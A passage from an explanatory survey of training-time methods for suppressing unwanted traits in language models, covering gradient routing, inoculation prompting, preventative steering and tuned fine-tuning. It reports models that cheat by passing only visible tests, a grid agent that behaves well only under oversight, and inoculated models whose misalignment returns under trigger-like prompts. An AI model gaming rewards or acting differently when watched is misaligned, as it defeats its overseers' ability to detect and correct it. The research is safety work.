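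Shilov and colleagues developed a version that needs fewer choices. It reserves one attention head and 64 other units in each block. If text is labelled hazardous, it updates only the reserved parts. If it is labelled safe, it trains the model with those parts switched off. Unlabelled text trains everything as usual. They tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. An attacker needed 350 fine-tuning steps to recover the biology knowledge of an unfiltered model, compared with 325 to 350 for two filtered models and 50 for a model treated with RMU. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

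They also measured how much hazardous knowledge leaks into the rest of the network. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens taught the remaining parts only as much as 965,000 tokens would teach an ordinary model, a leakage rate of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but leading models are thousands of times larger. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few sub-networks called experts. Hazardous text updates designated experts, and general text can't be routed to them.

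### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the loss or the network. Two papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), introduced it. If the training answers contain a behaviour that the developer doesn't want, the developer adds an instruction to the prompts requesting that behaviour, then removes it when people use the model.

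Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. If a model gives a bad token a probability of 1%, the gradient on that token's logit has size 0.99. If an instruction to misbehave raises the probability to 90%, the gradient shrinks to 0.1. Much of what the model still learns is what the instruction doesn't explain, such as how to write working code.

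In one test, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on programming answers that cheated by passing only the visible test. With two of four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than the original model. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets.

The prompt's wording can matter a great deal. Wichers and colleagues got good results against sycophancy with "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. These results come from at least five seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

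Inoculation can also hide the bad behaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models became misaligned again when they saw the training prompt. Harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning, had the same effect. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. This matters in practice because, as the paper notes, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

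Mixing bad examples with good ones has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code data, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate under that prompt was still 22% (the 25% and 22% rates are averages over several seeds).

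Later work has tried to predict or contain these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts restore the behaviour more strongly when their internal activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word in the inoculation prompt to keep ordinary language from triggering the behaviour. English synonyms of the word often triggered the behaviour anyway, as did prompts that negated the word, and the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

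### Adding a trait vector and then removing it

Preventative steering applies the same idea to activations. Researchers first collect a model's activations under prompts that bring out a trait and under prompts that suppress it. The average difference is the trait vector, v. During fine-tuning, they replace the activation h at one layer with

h + c·v

where c is the steering coefficient. After training they remove the vector.

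Suppose that fitting the training data requires a reading of 3 along the trait direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 3. If the added vector supplies 2, the weights need to supply only 1, which remains when the vector is removed after training. Adding 3 leaves no trait, and adding 5 overshoots to −2. Choosing c is therefore much like choosing λ, because the best value depends on how strongly the data teach the trait, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

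In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited the method on three models, raising c from 0 to 3. They fine-tuned the models on data that taught either hallucination (making things up) or sycophancy, and steered with the matching vector. The table shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded, and how strongly the model still showed the trait at c = 3.

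| Trait and model | Attack success, c = 0 | Attack success, c = 3 | Trait score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

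Hallucination steering changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success had occurred by c = 1.25, when the trait score was still above 96% on every model. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any sweep, so a developer who checked only general knowledge and the target trait would have missed the largest effect.

Steering mostly helped here, probably because it prevented some of the severe damage that the hallucination data did to refusals. Sycophancy steering was less consistent. On the 14B model, HarmBench results didn't change, success on StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, HarmBench results got worse and XSTest results improved slightly.

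Each point in the audit is a single run, so chance could explain some of the smaller changes, but it is much less likely to explain the falls of 39 to 85 points under hallucination steering. On Llama, however, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at c = 2.25 and then rose, so a higher coefficient was not always safer.

### Ordinary fine-tuning with better settings

The simplest single-objective design is plain fine-tuning, and its usual settings may harm safety unnecessarily. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset. They cut compliance with harmful requests from 16.0% to 4.6% by changing the learning rate, batch size, number of batches per update and length of training. They also tried several other methods, including a running average of the model's weights starting from the original model.

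| Method | Harmful compliance | Quality of ordinary answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 16.0% | 4.46 |
| Tuned settings | 4.6% | 4.89 |
| Squared (L2) penalty | 14.4% | 3.81 |
| Mixing in safe examples | 4.8% | 4.30 |
| Gradient projection with safe examples | 0.6% | 3.81 |
| Running average of weights | 2.7% | 4.33 |

Tuning the settings of plain fine-tuning worked much better than adding an L2 penalty. Gradient projection was safest on these requests, but it lowered the quality of ordinary answers. This method uses the gradient of a second loss without giving that loss a coefficient, so it falls between the two kinds of design.

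The tuned settings did not solve the problem everywhere. On the same Llama model, tuning cut compliance with a set of jailbreak prompts only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 63.5% to 13.3% on a small Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% on a small Phi model, while gradient projection cut it to 2.5% and 4.6%. The plain-request figures for Llama are also rough, because any answer containing a typical refusal phrase was counted as safe.

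A learning rate can act as a hidden penalty on drift. In the earlier one-parameter example, minimising (θ − 4)² plus a penalty with λ = 3 gives θ = 1. Taking 14 steps of size 0.01 from θ = 0 on the main loss alone gives θ ≈ 0.99. Kim and colleagues trained for longer when they lowered the learning rate, so their models did not simply learn less. But they found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to comply with more harmful requests.

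### A success outside safety

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, replaced a load-balancing penalty with a simple control rule in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024. Mixture-of-experts models work efficiently only if the experts receive similar numbers of tokens, so developers usually add an auxiliary loss that penalises imbalance. A small coefficient on this loss leaves some experts overloaded, while a large one makes the model select experts to balance the load rather than to improve accuracy.

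DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number added to its score only when the model chooses where to send a token. After each step, training lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones by a fixed amount. Suppose a token scores 0.60 for expert A, which is overloaded, and 0.58 for expert B, which is underused. If both biases start at zero and change by 0.001 per step, the token goes to B after 11 steps. The original scores still determine how much the chosen experts contribute to the output, and the biases add nothing to the gradient.

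DeepSeek reported better results on most benchmarks with bias adjustments than with a balancing loss. It still had to choose the size of each adjustment, and it kept a very weak balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. TopK sparse autoencoders similarly replace a sparsity penalty with a fixed number of active features, but choosing the wrong number still gives the wrong features.

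Load balancing is an unusually easy case because a program can count exactly how many tokens each expert receives, and changing a bias directly changes that count. No one can count a model's harmful tendencies this way, and no single number inside the model controls them.

### When one objective is not enough

A model trained on a single objective can still hack it, because removing a penalty doesn't fix a faulty reward. Ackermann and colleagues saw reward hacking when they trained a model against a language-model judge with no auxiliary term.

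Cloud and colleagues built a small example of the same problem. An agent on a grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and its reward penalised the ghost only in episodes with oversight. Agents trained on this reward alone learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and walk to it otherwise. The researchers then used gradient routing to train separate modules for the two targets from the few overseen episodes, and ran only the diamond module. With oversight in 5% of episodes, this worked about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. The result supports building a requirement into the architecture, but the researchers also had to train the part of the network that chooses between the modules.

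Added loss terms also sometimes beat the simpler alternative. In a comparison by Azarbal and colleagues, the KL penalty did better than mixing in safe examples.

The remaining settings also differ in how much training it takes to tune them. Developers can test the wording of an inoculation prompt before training by measuring how strongly it brings out the bad behaviour in the original model. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between this measure and the prompt's later effectiveness. The check failed on Qwen-2-7B, where no prompt produced any cheating before training, although several worked well in training. Testing a new steering coefficient requires another fine-tuning run, and testing a new data filter requires another pretraining run.

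### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare penalties and single-objective designs with equal tuning budgets. The closest is *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, which tests both kinds on the same models and datasets. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting did well in ordinary fine-tuning, although inoculation worked less well on a 7B model than on a 32B one. But both made it harder for the model to learn the narrow task when the task itself was undesirable, whereas Tan and colleagues had found that inoculated models still learned it.

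In reinforcement learning, pushing the model towards an evil trait could stop it from learning the task at all. This is probably because the model trains on its own answers, and an evil version rarely gives answers that earn a reward.

Mixing in carefully chosen safe examples worked best overall, and it uses a single loss. This is some evidence for single-objective designs, but the method has its own settings, including how many examples to add. The researchers also had to train several misaligned models before they could choose the examples. Results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest testing a model trained this way on prompts that resemble the bad training data, as well as on general questions.

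A fair comparison would also require choosing whether to test the same number of versions of each design or to give each the same computing time. Testing ten values of λ for a fine-tuning penalty takes ten short runs on an existing model, while testing ten versions of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take ten pretraining runs of 550 billion tokens each. With equal computing time, a team could test thousands of penalties for every filter, but would then have to correct for a much larger selection bias.
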